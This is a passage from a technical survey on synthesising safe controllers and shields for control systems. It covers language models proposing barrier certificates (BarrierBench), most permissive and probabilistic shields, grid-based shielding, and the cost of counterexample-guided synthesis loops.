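Splitting boxes can also take a lot of computation. For a traffic model with only two state variables and K = 1, four boxes were not enough to certify safety, and refinement ended with 103,000 boxes.

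### Language models as proposers

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained network with a general-purpose language model. The benchmark has 100 problems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of them require a controller as well as a barrier certificate. The prompt contains the equations of motion, the starting states, the unsafe states and an instruction to write formulas with actual numbers in them.

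Each attempt goes through these steps:

- The system searches a database of solved problems and gives the model the most similar one as an example.
- The model proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller.
- The checker tests the conditions at 5,000 sampled states and discards a candidate that fails at any of them.
- An SMT solver checks the remaining candidates over all states.
- If a candidate fails, the next prompt includes the violated conditions and the counterexamples.

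The model first adjusts the coefficients and keeps the form of the formula. From the third refinement on, it may add or remove terms. After four refinements it starts again with a new form. It can try up to five forms, with five candidates each, for a maximum of 25 candidates per problem.

One of the solved problems is easy to check by hand. Its equations simplify to x₁′ = −0.01x₂ and x₂′ = 0.01x₁, and the model produced the certificate x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The sum of squares is at most 0.4625 at any starting state and at least 0.5625 at any unsafe one, so the certificate is negative at the former and positive at the latter, as required. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.0001, so the certificate never increases.

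That plant almost comes to rest after one step. In another example, each of the four state variables has its own command, so the problem is easier than it looks. Balancing a pendulum is more difficult because a single push has to control both the angle and the velocity.

With a single prompt and no feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. With the full system, they solved 90 and 46. Newer models have since replaced both and may solve more problems from a single prompt.

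With an example from the database, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 problems on the first attempt, eight more than without one. It solved another 41 after at least one failure. Taheri and colleagues credit the feedback, but the single-prompt baseline allowed only one attempt, and repeated attempts without feedback might also have solved some of those 41 problems. A baseline of 25 independent attempts would have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of repetition.

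The ten unsolved problems mostly combine trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model never found a valid certificate. For others, the SMT solver timed out or could not decide whether a candidate was valid, so a valid one may have gone unproved.

A language model that only proposes candidates can't cause a false proof, but here the model also helps check them. It chooses a solver for each problem and, where the solver can't handle a function such as sine, may replace the function with a Taylor approximation, a polynomial that is accurate near a chosen point. Unless the check also accounts for the polynomial's error, the proof applies to a slightly different plant.

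Taheri and colleagues also describe a system by Bayat and colleagues (2025) in which language models turn a specification in ordinary language into control code that a formal tool then verifies. The tool can show that the code meets the formal specification, but a person still has to check whether that specification matches what the engineer meant.

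## One safe controller or all safe actions

CEGIS stops at the first candidate that passes verification. For the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d, it returned u = −0.5x, although u = −0.3x and u = −0.8x would also have passed. One safe controller is enough to drive the plant, but an ideal shield allows every command after which the plant can still be kept safe. At x = 0, the controller outputs 0, but any command the motor can deliver would be safe.

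### The most permissive shield

A controllable invariant is a set of safe states, each of which has at least one command that keeps the plant inside the set, whatever the disturbance. Unlike an inductive invariant, it isn't tied to one finished controller. The union of two controllable invariants is also a controllable invariant, so there is a largest one. The most permissive shield allows exactly the commands that can lead only to states in this largest set.

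On a finite model, a computer finds the set by elimination:

```
keep = all states that are not unsafe
repeat until a round removes nothing:
    remove every state in which each command may lead outside keep
in each remaining state, allow the commands that lead only into keep
```

Suppose a car approaches a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 metres per step. At each step, the controller can raise or lower the speed by 1 or keep it the same, and the car then moves at the new speed. It crashes if it reaches the wall. The algorithm first removes the crash states. It then removes speed 2 at 1 metre from the wall and speed 3 at 1 or 2 metres, because even braking leads to a crash. The next round removes speed 3 at 3 metres, since braking there leads to speed 2 at 1 metre, and the round after that removes nothing. At speed 2 and 4 metres from the wall, the shield allows the car to brake or hold its speed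 but not to accelerate. At the same speed and 2 metres, it allows only braking.

The loop must end because each round except the last removes at least one of finitely many states. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the result makes every policy safe and never changes a policy that was already safe.

### The allowed commands in the example

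In the one-dimensional plant, u = −0.5x keeps every state from −1 to 1 within that range, so the largest controllable invariant is the whole safe range. The most permissive shield therefore allows a command u if:

|1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9 and |u| ≤ 0.8

The limit of 0.9 leaves room for a disturbance of 0.1.

| State x | Allowed commands | Command of u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.3 | −0.25 |
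| 1 | −0.8 to −0.3 | −0.5 |

Over all pairs of a safe state and a command within the motor's limits, the shield allows 68%.

Elimination finishes immediately here, but it can run forever on a continuous state space. Suppose a weaker motor limits the command to 0.2 in magnitude. From x = 1, the next state could then be 1.1 even with the strongest correction. The first round removes all states above 0.917 in magnitude, the second those above 0.847, and the third those above 0.789. These bounds approach 0.5 without reaching it, but algebra gives 0.5 directly. At x = 0.5, a command of −0.2 keeps the next state at or below 0.5. From any higher state, a disturbance of 0.1 at every step increases the excess over 0.5 by at least a fifth each time, so the plant eventually becomes unsafe.

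### CESAR's argument

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automate this kind of algebra. Their system fills in the blanks of a control envelope, a program that describes a whole family of safe controllers. One example is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller acts at least every T seconds. The train can stay safe if e − p > v²/2B, and braking is then always allowed. Accelerating is allowed if:

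e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

The first two terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the last is its braking distance afterwards. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T = 1 second, the train needs more than 200 metres to stay safe and more than 241 metres to be allowed to accelerate.

Kabra and colleagues argue that CEGIS does not suit this task. A valid envelope is trivial to find, since one that covers no states satisfies every safety requirement. The difficulty is finding the best one, which means comparing it with all other valid envelopes. In place of the usual ∃k ∀x: F(k, x), the requirement is:

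∃k: (∀x: F(k, x)) and, for every k′ with (∀x: F(k′, x)), k is at least as permissive as k′

To refute the claim that k is best, a verifier would have to produce a more permissive envelope k′ and prove it safe for all inputs x, so a single input would not suffice as a counterexample.

CESAR starts with the states in which the controller can stay safe by holding one action for ever. It then adds states from which the controller can reach those states by switching actions a limited number of times. In one problem, a robot that can move only left or down has to follow a corridor round a corner. Moving down for ever is safe only in the vertical section. Allowing one switch adds the horizontal section, provided the robot can't cross the corridor's width between two control steps.

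To test whether an envelope is the best possible, the method searches for states from which the environment can force a failure. If these and the envelope's states together cover every state, no better envelope exists. CESAR solved eight problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and six of the solutions passed this test, which the researchers carried out by hand. The other two problems have differential equations that CESAR could not solve exactly. Its main algebraic step also becomes extremely slow as formulas grow. One problem timed out after 20 minutes, but took 26 seconds once Kabra and colleagues simplified the intermediate formulas.

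In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to requirements that the system reach a goal. They give each decision point a formula that describes states from which the controller can still succeed. They prove that a most permissive solution always exists, but their algorithm looks for solutions that a computer can check quickly while the system runs, and these may allow fewer actions.

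### How close CEGIS can come

Kabra and colleagues' own results suggest one answer to the objection. They prove that any controllable invariant, even a small one, gives a valid envelope, which allows every command that keeps the system inside the invariant. CEGIS can find a controller together with an invariant, and VRL's shield then checks whether the network's command leads into that invariant. If the invariant is the range from −1 to 1, this check allows every command in the table above, so a single controller can be enough to build the most permissive shield.

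However, CEGIS accepts any invariant that contains the starting states. If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, the loop could stop with the range from −1/3 to 1/3 as its invariant. The resulting shield would allow only commands between about −0.23 and 0.23 at x = 0, and would never let the network move the plant outside the invariant.

An engineer can use CEGIS to find a more permissive shield by adding an objective. For example, a shield like that of Aegis lets a command through if it is within a margin m of the fallback command −kx. With k = 0.5, the largest safe margin is 0.2, and the shield allows 25% of the state–command pairs. The engineer can ask CEGIS for a safe shield that allows more than 25%, then for one that allows more than the shield it just found, until it reports that none exists. Each request has the usual exists-for-all form. The best shield in this template has k = 0.8 and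 m = 0.5, and it allows 53% of the pairs.

That result is optimal only for the chosen score and template. The template excludes the remaining commands because it uses the same margin at every state, although the plant tolerates larger deviations near x = 0. A richer template with separate upper and lower limits that vary with x could reach 68%, but it has more constants to find. The engineer also has to set a minimum improvement for each request, or the gains could shrink indefinitely. Another option is to fix the controller and optimise the margin afterwards, as Aegis does, but the fixed controller may rule out the best combination. With k = 0.5, for example, no margin allows more than 25%.

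CEGIS can sometimes prove that a shield is the best possible. For the plant with the weak motor, the proof needs a controller that keeps the state between −0.5 and 0.5 and a disturbance that forces a failure from anywhere outside that range. Each must work from every state in its region, so searching for them together is again an exists-for-all problem. The engineer also has to supply a template for the disturbance. Kabra and colleagues are right that checking safety alone can't establish optimality, but their argument doesn't rule out a CEGIS loop that searches for evidence of both safety and optimality.

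### Dividing the state space into cells

The main alternative to formulas is to divide the state space into a finite grid and run the elimination on its cells. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The player can hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only at a height of 4 metres or more. The grid model links one cell to another if a command can take the ball from some state in the first to some state in the second. If the model contains every such link, a shield that is safe on the grid is also safe for the real plant.

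A coarse grid makes the shield less permissive, because the shield must allow the same commands throughout a cell. In the one-dimensional plant, with a single cell from −1 to 1, the shield allows no commands, because no single command is safe at both ends. With two equal cells it allows 31% of the state–command pairs, with four it allows 50%, and with eight it allows 59%.

Each state variable multiplies the number of grid cells by the number of intervals it is divided into. With 100 intervals per variable, a pendulum has 10,000 cells and a cart-pole 100 million. The 18-variable oscillator that VRL shielded would have 10³⁶. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues used a grid of 1.43 million cells (1,300 intervals for velocity, 550 for height, and two modes) in their later tool, Uppaal Coshy. Building the shield took 218 seconds. They note that a coarser grid would have made the shield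 less permissive or left it with no allowed commands.

Choosing different variables can considerably reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) explains that a grid often fits a plant's motion badly, which creates many links between cells and makes the shield too cautious. For some plants, no grid works in the original variables. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant in flight, 1,300 cells were enough and the tool took 5 seconds. However, someone has to find such a transformation, and most plants have no equally obvious one.

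The grid must also represent the plant accurately. Uppaal Coshy simulated only nine starting states per cell for the bouncing ball, and a missed transition between cells could make a dangerous command appear safe. Tests gave strong statistical evidence of safety, but not a proof. None of the 10,000 runs with a controller trained under the shield failed, which puts the probability of failure in a 120-second run below about 0.053% with 99% confidence.

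A margin can provide the missing proof for simpler plants. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) checks trajectories from the centre of each cell and requires them to stay far enough inside the limits that every other trajectory from the cell is safe too. In the one-dimensional plant, the states in a cell 0.5 wide lie up to 0.25 from its centre. One step under the same command stretches that distance to 0.3, so the next state from the centre must stay at least 0.3 inside the limit for every disturbance.

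Without such a step, the guarantee applies only to the grid. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests shields on a model of an aircraft that must stay aligned with a runway. The model has 16 states, one for each combination of five sideways-error values and three heading-error values, plus a failure state. The paper's guarantees cover finite models like this one, and a continuous system would need a separate bound on the approximation error.

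Kabra and colleagues criticise numerical shields for scaling poorly and lacking rigorous guarantees. The lack of guarantees comes from sampling the grid, and a large enough margin corrects it. Their point about parameters is harder to answer, because the train formula works for any values of A, B and T, whereas a grid would need three more dimensions or a new computation for each combination of values.

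A grid produces a complete list of allowed commands, which a network can use while it learns. In their 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues found that training under the shield gave better results than adding it after training. In the later demonstration, a learner penalised only for hitting the ball never hit it and failed in all 10,000 runs. Under the shield, it learned to keep the ball bouncing with about 35 hits in 120 seconds.

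### Shields that accept some risk

If every command carries some chance of failure, elimination removes every state. Even when a few risk-free commands remain, they may not be enough for the system to do its job. Probabilistic shields therefore accept a limited risk. For each command, Tempest calculates the probability of failure if the system takes that command and then acts as safely as possible. As Pranger and Könighofer explain, the shield allows the command if this risk is within a chosen threshold. If no command qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

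This threshold applies to each command separately, so the risks can accumulate. A drone that follows ten commands, each with an independent 5% chance of a crash, crashes about 40% of the time. One could instead limit the probability of failure over the whole run, but then there may be no single most permissive shield.

Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. The system moves to state A or state B with equal probability. Each state has a safe command and an unsafe command that always leads to failure, and the probability of failure may be at most 50%. A policy that chooses the unsafe command only in A, or only in B, fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both states always fails.

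Suppose the system is in A and the policy chooses the bad command. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in B, which can't be observed in the current run. If the shield blocks the command, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the bad command in both states, it breaks the limit. So no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues construct a similar example for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

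With absolute safety, an engineer can merge two safe shields by allowing whatever either allows, and the result is still safe, so a single best shield exists. Here, one shield can allow the bad command in A and another can allow it in B, but the merged shield can fail every time. Heck and colleagues therefore look for a saturated shield, one that can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. There are usually many saturated shields, and none is best in every respect.

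One practical method starts with a shield that allows only the safest commands. The method then goes through a log of the policy's past choices and adds each one if the enlarged shield still stays within the risk limit. The order matters, because a choice added early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a more valuable one later. The shield also needs memory, because the commands it can allow may depend on the risks the policy has already taken.

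They tested the shields on policies trained without regard to safety. These results are for a 20% limit on the probability of failure:

| Task | Failures without shield | Choices allowed by zero-risk shield | Per-command threshold: failures / choices allowed | Shield built from log: failures / choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
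| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Drone, about 87,000 states | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The per-command threshold broke the limit on two tasks. On the larger drone task, it allowed more choices than the log-based shield and had fewer failures, but nothing guaranteed that result in advance. In the corridor, the policy stayed within the limit without a shield, but the log-based shield still blocked about 3% of its choices.

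The log-based shields needed between 40 and 391 megabytes of extra memory, compared with about 1 to 11 for the zero-risk shields. They still answered at least 1,600 queries per second, including simulation time. All four models are finite, and the method requires their exact transition probabilities.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates safety from recorded transitions instead. The method looks for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the exact probabilities were known, repeatedly removing states that fail this condition would again find the largest such set. The guarantee weakens over longer runs. With ε = 0.01, it ensures only about a 37% chance of staying inside for 100 consecutive periods of N steps. The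 statistical guarantee also applies to a set chosen before the data are collected, so engineers who use the same data to search for the set and update the shield need a separate argument to certify the result.

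## Why the cost grows

If a CEGIS loop runs for n rounds, its total running time is:

T = (S₁ + V₁) + (S₂ + V₂) + … + (Sₙ + Vₙ)

Here Sᵢ is the time the synthesiser takes to find a candidate in round i, and Vᵢ is the time the verifier takes to check it. A loop can be slow because it needs many rounds, its proofs take a long time, or candidates are hard to find.

In one of their algorithms for digital circuits, Bloem and colleagues replaced the "for all" over some true-or-false variables with a separate copy of the formula for each value. This made each query larger but reduced the number of rounds, and the algorithm ran more than ten times faster. They could not have done this for every variable, because each variable expanded this way doubles the size of the formula.

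### How much a counterexample rules out

If there are N candidates, the loop ends within N rounds, because each failed round eliminates at least one. This bound is rarely useful, because N grows exponentially with the number of constants in the template. If each constant has 100 possible values, three constants give a million candidates and ten give 10²⁰. The loop is practical only if a typical counterexample eliminates many candidates at once.

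Some counterexamples eliminate only one candidate program. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs and the synthesiser chooses among 101 programs. One program always outputs 0. Each of the others outputs 1 on a single input, different for each program, and 0 everywhere else. If the always-0 program is correct and the synthesiser tries it last, each counterexample is the one input where the current candidate outputs 1. All the remaining candidates output 0 there, so the loop fails 100 times before it reaches the correct program. A synthesiser that tried the always-0 program first would finish in the first round.

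Jha and Seshia relate the number of examples a loop needs to the teaching dimension, a quantity from machine-learning theory. A teacher who knows the correct program picks examples that single it out from the other candidates, and the teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the hardest program to teach. In the class of 101 programs it is 100. To teach the always-0 program, the teacher has to show every input, because if one were left out, the program that outputs 1 on that input would still fit the examples. The teaching dimension is never more than the number of candidates minus one, and this class reaches that maximum.

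Their theorem gives the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs. It assumes a finite set of candidates and a complete specification, meaning that exactly one candidate is correct. Safety specifications are rarely complete in this sense. For example, u = −kx is safe for the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d with any k from 0.3 to 0.8, so a first guess of k = 0.5 needs no counterexamples.

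The proof also requires the loop's examples to single out the correct program by themselves. This fails if the verifier can accept a candidate, because acceptance shows that the candidate is correct on every input. In the class of 101 programs, a synthesiser that starts with the always-0 program never needs more than one counterexample. Either the verifier accepts the program, or it returns the one input where the correct program outputs 1, which identifies that program. The teaching dimension therefore measures how hard a program is to identify from examples alone, but some CEGIS loops need fewer counterexamples than that.

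Better counterexamples could reduce the number of rounds, but finding the best ones is hard. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite synthesis problem with the fewest queries is NP-hard. Each counterexample eliminates a group of wrong candidates, and finding the fewest groups that together cover every wrong candidate is the minimum set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

### A bound for real-valued constants

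With real-valued constants there are infinitely many candidates, so counting them gives no bound. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, obtain one by measuring the volume of the remaining candidates. They look for a control Lyapunov function of the form:

V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x)

The terms g are fixed in advance, usually as products of state variables, and the loop has to find the r coefficients.

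When V fails at some state, the method gets a command for that state from a demonstrator. The demonstrator is an existing controller that engineers believe works but haven't proved correct, such as an optimiser too slow to run on the device. The next V must be positive at that state and decrease under the demonstrated command. With the state and command fixed, both conditions are linear inequalities in V's coefficients. Each counterexample therefore makes a flat cut through the region of remaining candidates and removes the part containing the failed one.

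The cut made after a candidate fails always removes a substantial part of the region if the candidate was near the middle, but may remove very little if it was near the edge. The method therefore proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. According to a result that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan cite, each round then removes at least about 1/r of the remaining volume.

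Suppose every coefficient starts between −Δ and Δ, and the loop gives up once the remaining volume is smaller than that of a cube with sides of 2δ. The number of rounds is then at most:

r × ln(Δ/δ) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

This grows roughly with the square of r. They obtain a better bound by looking only for robust solutions, which still work if the coefficients move by up to δ. The loop can then stop when the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ. The ellipsoid shrinks to at most 8/9 of its previous volume in each round, so the bound becomes:

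r × ln(Δ/δ) / −ln(8/9)

This bound grows in proportion to r. If Δ is 1,000 times δ, the first bound is about 656 rounds for 10 coefficients and 68,700 for 100. The second is about 587 rounds for 10 coefficients and 5,900 for 100. The second stopping rule is also easier to apply, because the volume of an ellipsoid is simple to compute, while the exact volume of a many-sided region is extremely hard to compute in high dimensions.

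Both bounds assume that V is linear in its coefficients, that the coefficients have known limits, and that the synthesiser proposes the centre of the ellipsoid every time. They also depend on the demonstrator. Without it, a counterexample would only require that *some* command makes V decrease. The candidates that satisfy this need not form a convex region, so the argument about cuts would fail.

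A faulty demonstrator can make the search fail but can't produce a false proof, since the verifier still checks the final V. A failed search rules out only robust functions in the template that decrease under the demonstrator's commands, so another function might work with different commands. The bounds also limit only the number of rounds, not the time each proof takes.

VRL has no such bound, because it can halve a region indefinitely. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, it never had to join more than four programs, though that number excludes the failed attempts in between.

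### The size of a certificate

VRL's verifier has to find the coefficients of a polynomial barrier certificate. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! × d!) coefficients if it includes every possible term. With 2 variables and degree 4, there are 15 coefficients. With 16 variables, there are 153 at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

Zhu and colleagues tested three plants at these degrees, with a limit of two hours:

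| Plant | Variables | Degree | Coefficients | Verification (s) | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | none in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 15 | 22.6 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 45 | 23.6 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 15 | none in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 70 | 24.0 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
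| Self-driving car | 4 | 8 | 495 | 25.1 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 8 | 735,471 | none in 2 hours | – | – |

For the platoon, raising the degree from 2 to 4 multiplied the number of coefficients by 32 but only tripled the verification time. The number of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to verification time for small problems, where other work probably takes much of the time. At degree 8, it is a plausible explanation for the failure. To show that a polynomial of degree 8 in 16 variables is a sum of squares, the solver needs a Gram matrix with 4,845 rows and columns, or about 11.7 million distinct entries. It must also satisfy one equation for each of the polynomial's 735,471 coefficients. A standard interior-point solver uses a second matrix with a row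 and a column for each equation. Stored in full, that matrix would take up less than 200 megabytes at degree 4 but about 4 terabytes at degree 8. The test machine had 64 gigabytes of memory.

Non-linear motion makes this worse, because the verifier must also check a condition on the next state. The Duffing oscillator has an x³ term, so substituting its next state into a certificate of degree 4 gives a polynomial of degree 12, even though the oscillator has only two state variables.

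The pendulum and the car failed at degree 2 for the opposite reason. Zhu and colleagues explain that a low-degree template may not be permissive enough to contain an invariant. In two variables, a bounded region described by a single quadratic inequality is an ellipse. An ellipse containing every starting state between −20° and 20° in both variables must reach at least 28.3° in one of them. At degree 4, the region η⁴ + ω⁴ ≤ 2 × 20⁴ contains the same states and reaches only 23.8°. If the safety limit were 25° in both variables, no single quadratic certificate could cover all the starting states, whatever the controller. VRL could try several smaller ellipses, but each would itself have to be an invariant.

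Each attempted proof should be quick with only 6 or 15 coefficients. The two hours probably went on repeated attempts, as VRL halved the region and tried again. A template that is too small can therefore lengthen the whole search even though it makes each proof faster.

A higher degree also increases running time, because the shield evaluates the polynomial at every control step. For the self-driving car, moving from degree 4 to degree 8 added about a second to verification and reduced interventions by 4%, but it raised the shield's added running time from 6.97% to 26.85%. For the pendulum, the same change reduced interventions by 24% with little extra running time, because its polynomial grew only from 15 terms to 45.

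### What the synthesiser has to solve

VRL's controllers grow much more slowly than their certificates. A linear controller needs one constant per state variable plus a constant term, so the platoon's has 17. Synthesis can still be slow, because VRL must query the network at every simulated state. Zhu and colleagues report that these queries took up most of the time needed to build the shield for each of the seven simplest plants.

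In an ordinary CEGIS loop, the synthesis problem also grows each round because each new candidate has to pass every stored case. If each stored case adds the same amount of work, the total synthesis time grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 rounds would take four times as long as 50. Solvers that reuse earlier deductions can reduce this growth. VRL avoids it because each new program only has to work near the latest counterexample.

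Constants also make synthesis harder, because a synthesiser may find the right form of program quickly but then spend many rounds adjusting a number in it. The earlier example of the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d was an extreme case, in which the gains approached 0.3 without reaching it.

*Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with a method called CEGIS(T). When a candidate fails, CEGIS(T) removes its constants and passes the remaining form to a theory solver, which reasons directly about numbers and inequalities. The solver looks for constants that make the form correct on all inputs. If it finds none, it returns a constraint that guides the synthesiser's next proposal. For the form u = −kx, safety for every x and d requires k to lie between 0.3 and 0.8. One such calculation would replace the endless sequence of guesses,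 but it is a harder query, so the method helps only if the solver can handle the formulas involved.

### Evidence from families of Markov chains

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues have compared CEGIS with abstraction refinement on the same problems, which involve Markov chains, models in which each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. In the task described in *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019), an engineer writes a model with gaps and lists a few options for each. Every way of filling the gaps gives a different chain, and the tool looks for one whose probability of reaching a bad state is below a limit. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of gaps, and finding a suitable one is NP-complete.

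*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) shows how quickly such a family can grow. In Herman's protocol, identical stations in a ring flip coins to recover from a disordered state, and the designer chooses how biased the coins are. Nine possible biases give a family of nine chains. Giving each station one bit of memory raises the number to 648, and letting the station's decisions also depend on the protocol's token bits raises the number to 10,368.

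CEGIS picks one chain and calculates its probability of failure. If that exceeds the limit, it looks for a part of the chain that exceeds the limit by itself. Any other chain with the same options in that part must also exceed the limit, so CEGIS eliminates them all at once.

Abstraction refinement first merges all the chains in the family into one model that can choose a different option each time it reaches a gap. It then calculates the model's lowest and highest possible probabilities of failure. If the lowest is above the limit, every chain exceeds the limit. If the limit lies between the two, the method splits the family and repeats the calculation on each part. The bounds can be loose because a real chain must use the same option every time it reaches a given gap.

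An example from Andriushchenko and colleagues has two gaps, X and Y, with two options each:

| X | Y | Probability of reaching the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The limit on the failure probability is 0.3, so only the last chain is acceptable. The first chain fails along a path that involves both gaps, so an ordinary counterexample eliminates only that chain. The same happens with the next two, and CEGIS may have to try all four. But if X is 1, the failure probability is at least 0.6 whatever Y is. A counterexample that uses this bound eliminates both chains with X = 1 in one round.

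Their hybrid method gets such bounds from the merged model and uses them to build better counterexamples. It alternates between the two approaches and gives more time to whichever has been eliminating chains faster. The tests concentrate on limits that no chain can meet, so that a lucky early guess cannot end the search. In the harder version of each problem, the limit is closer to what the best chain can achieve:

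| Problem | Number of chains | CEGIS (s), easier / harder | Abstraction refinement (s), easier / harder | Hybrid (s), easier / harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65,000 | 30 / 93 | 486 / 540 | 6 / 33 |
| Maze | 1 million | 5,449 / 6,069 | 17 / 26 | 7 / 9 |
| DPM | 43 million | 2,488 / 2,782 | 25 / 81 | 23 / 76 |
| Pole | 1.3 million | over 2 hours / over 2 hours | 12 / 23 | 1 / 6 |
| Herman | 500 | over 2 hours / over 2 hours | 86 / 269 | 9 / 29 |

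CEGIS beat abstraction refinement only on Grid. On the easier version of Grid, CEGIS took 613 rounds of about 0.05 seconds each, while abstraction refinement took 5,325 rounds. On Maze, CEGIS took 290 rounds, but each lasted about 19 seconds, nearly 400 times as long as on Grid. Abstraction refinement finished Maze in 49 rounds of about a third of a second each. Maze was therefore harder for CEGIS than the easier version of Grid, even though it took fewer rounds.

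Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that CEGIS does well when counterexamples are quick to find and involve few gaps. Abstraction refinement does well when the merged model stays small and its bounds are tight. Neither condition holds for Herman, which was difficult for both methods although its family has only about 500 chains. The size of a family is therefore not enough to predict how hard it is to search.

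The hybrid was the fastest method in all ten tests, though its margin varied widely. On DPM it barely improved on abstraction refinement, because it had to refine the family many times before its counterexamples became useful. On Herman it was about nine times faster, because even the bounds from the first merged model led to much better counterexamples.

Part of the hybrid's advantage comes from accepting weaker counterexamples that take less time to build. On the easier version of Maze, the older CEGIS method took 0.247 seconds on average to build a counterexample, which involved 21% of the gaps. The new method took about 0.009 seconds, so it could build about 27 counterexamples in the same time, but they involved 38% of the gaps. Maze has 20 gaps with two options each, so a counterexample that involves 4 gaps can eliminate 1/16 of the family, while one that involves 8 can eliminate at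 most 1/256.

The researchers also enlarged a variant of Herman's protocol from about 5,000 chains to 3.1 million. Abstraction refinement took 30 seconds to prove that no chain in the small family met the limit, and 47 hours to prove it for the large one. Checking every chain in the large family separately would have taken only a little over 27 hours. Abstraction refinement can be slower because it may have to analyse nearly two merged models for every chain, and each merged model can be larger than a single chain. The hybrid's time rose from 7 seconds to 13.4 minutes. It found the best chain in the large family in 16.8 minutes, and one guaranteed to be within 5% of the best in 5.1 minutes.

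### Limits close to the best achievable value

Every method in the table took longer when the limit was closer to the best achievable probability, except where CEGIS timed out on both versions. A simple case shows why. Suppose a system can fail in ten places, each with its own gap, and each gap has two options that both add 0.05 to the probability of failure. All 1,024 chains then fail with probability 0.5. If the limit is 0.1, any three places together exceed it, so a counterexample needs only three gaps and eliminates 128 chains. If the limit is 0.46, nine places add up to only 0.45, so a counterexample needs all ten gaps and eliminates one chain.

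Abstraction refinement has a similar difficulty. If its lower bound for each place is 0.04 instead of the true 0.05, the total lower bound is 0.4. The method can then reject the whole family when the limit is 0.1, but when the limit is 0.46 it has to split the family until the bounds are more accurate.

Controllers with real-valued constants can also be harder to find when the requirements are tight. A weaker motor can shrink the range of safe gains to a single value. In the robust bound of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, δ measures the room around a solution. Halving δ raises the bound by about six rounds per coefficient. If a solution has no room around it, the bound doesn't guarantee that the loop will find it.

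### When checking is easier than finding

Seshia's condition for CEGIS, that verification should be much easier than synthesis, holds for short, loop-free programs that work on fixed-width numbers. Checking such a program is a SAT problem, while finding one is a harder exists-forall problem. CEGIS replaces the exists-forall problem with a series of SAT queries, which works well if the series is short.

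For linear plants without disturbance, solving a series of linear programs is often enough to calculate the maximal output admissible set that Aegis uses. Verification can also be quick if the proof covers a fixed period and a small set of starting states, as in many of VEL's test problems.

VRL's case is less clear, because its verifier must also solve an exists-for-all problem to find a certificate. For the 8-car platoon, the synthesiser chooses 17 constants and the verifier must then find 4,845 coefficients. This is practical because the search for the certificate is convex, unlike the search for the program.

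The timings suggest that verification takes a larger share of the time on larger plants. At degree 4, verification took 24 seconds for the self-driving car and 540 seconds for the platoon. Building the complete shields took 185 and 1,217 seconds in the main experiments, so verification would account for about 13% and 44% of the total. These shares are rough because the verification times and the totals come from different experiments. The car's shield intervened 236 times in one and 128,851 times in the other, so the networks or the settings must have differed.

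The number of variables alone doesn't determine how long it takes to build a shield. The 18-variable oscillator has 7,315 possible terms at degree 4, yet VRL built its shield in just over half the time it took for the two-variable pendulum, which required three programs. The 4-car platoon, with 8 variables and four programs, took 609 seconds, about as long as the oscillator.

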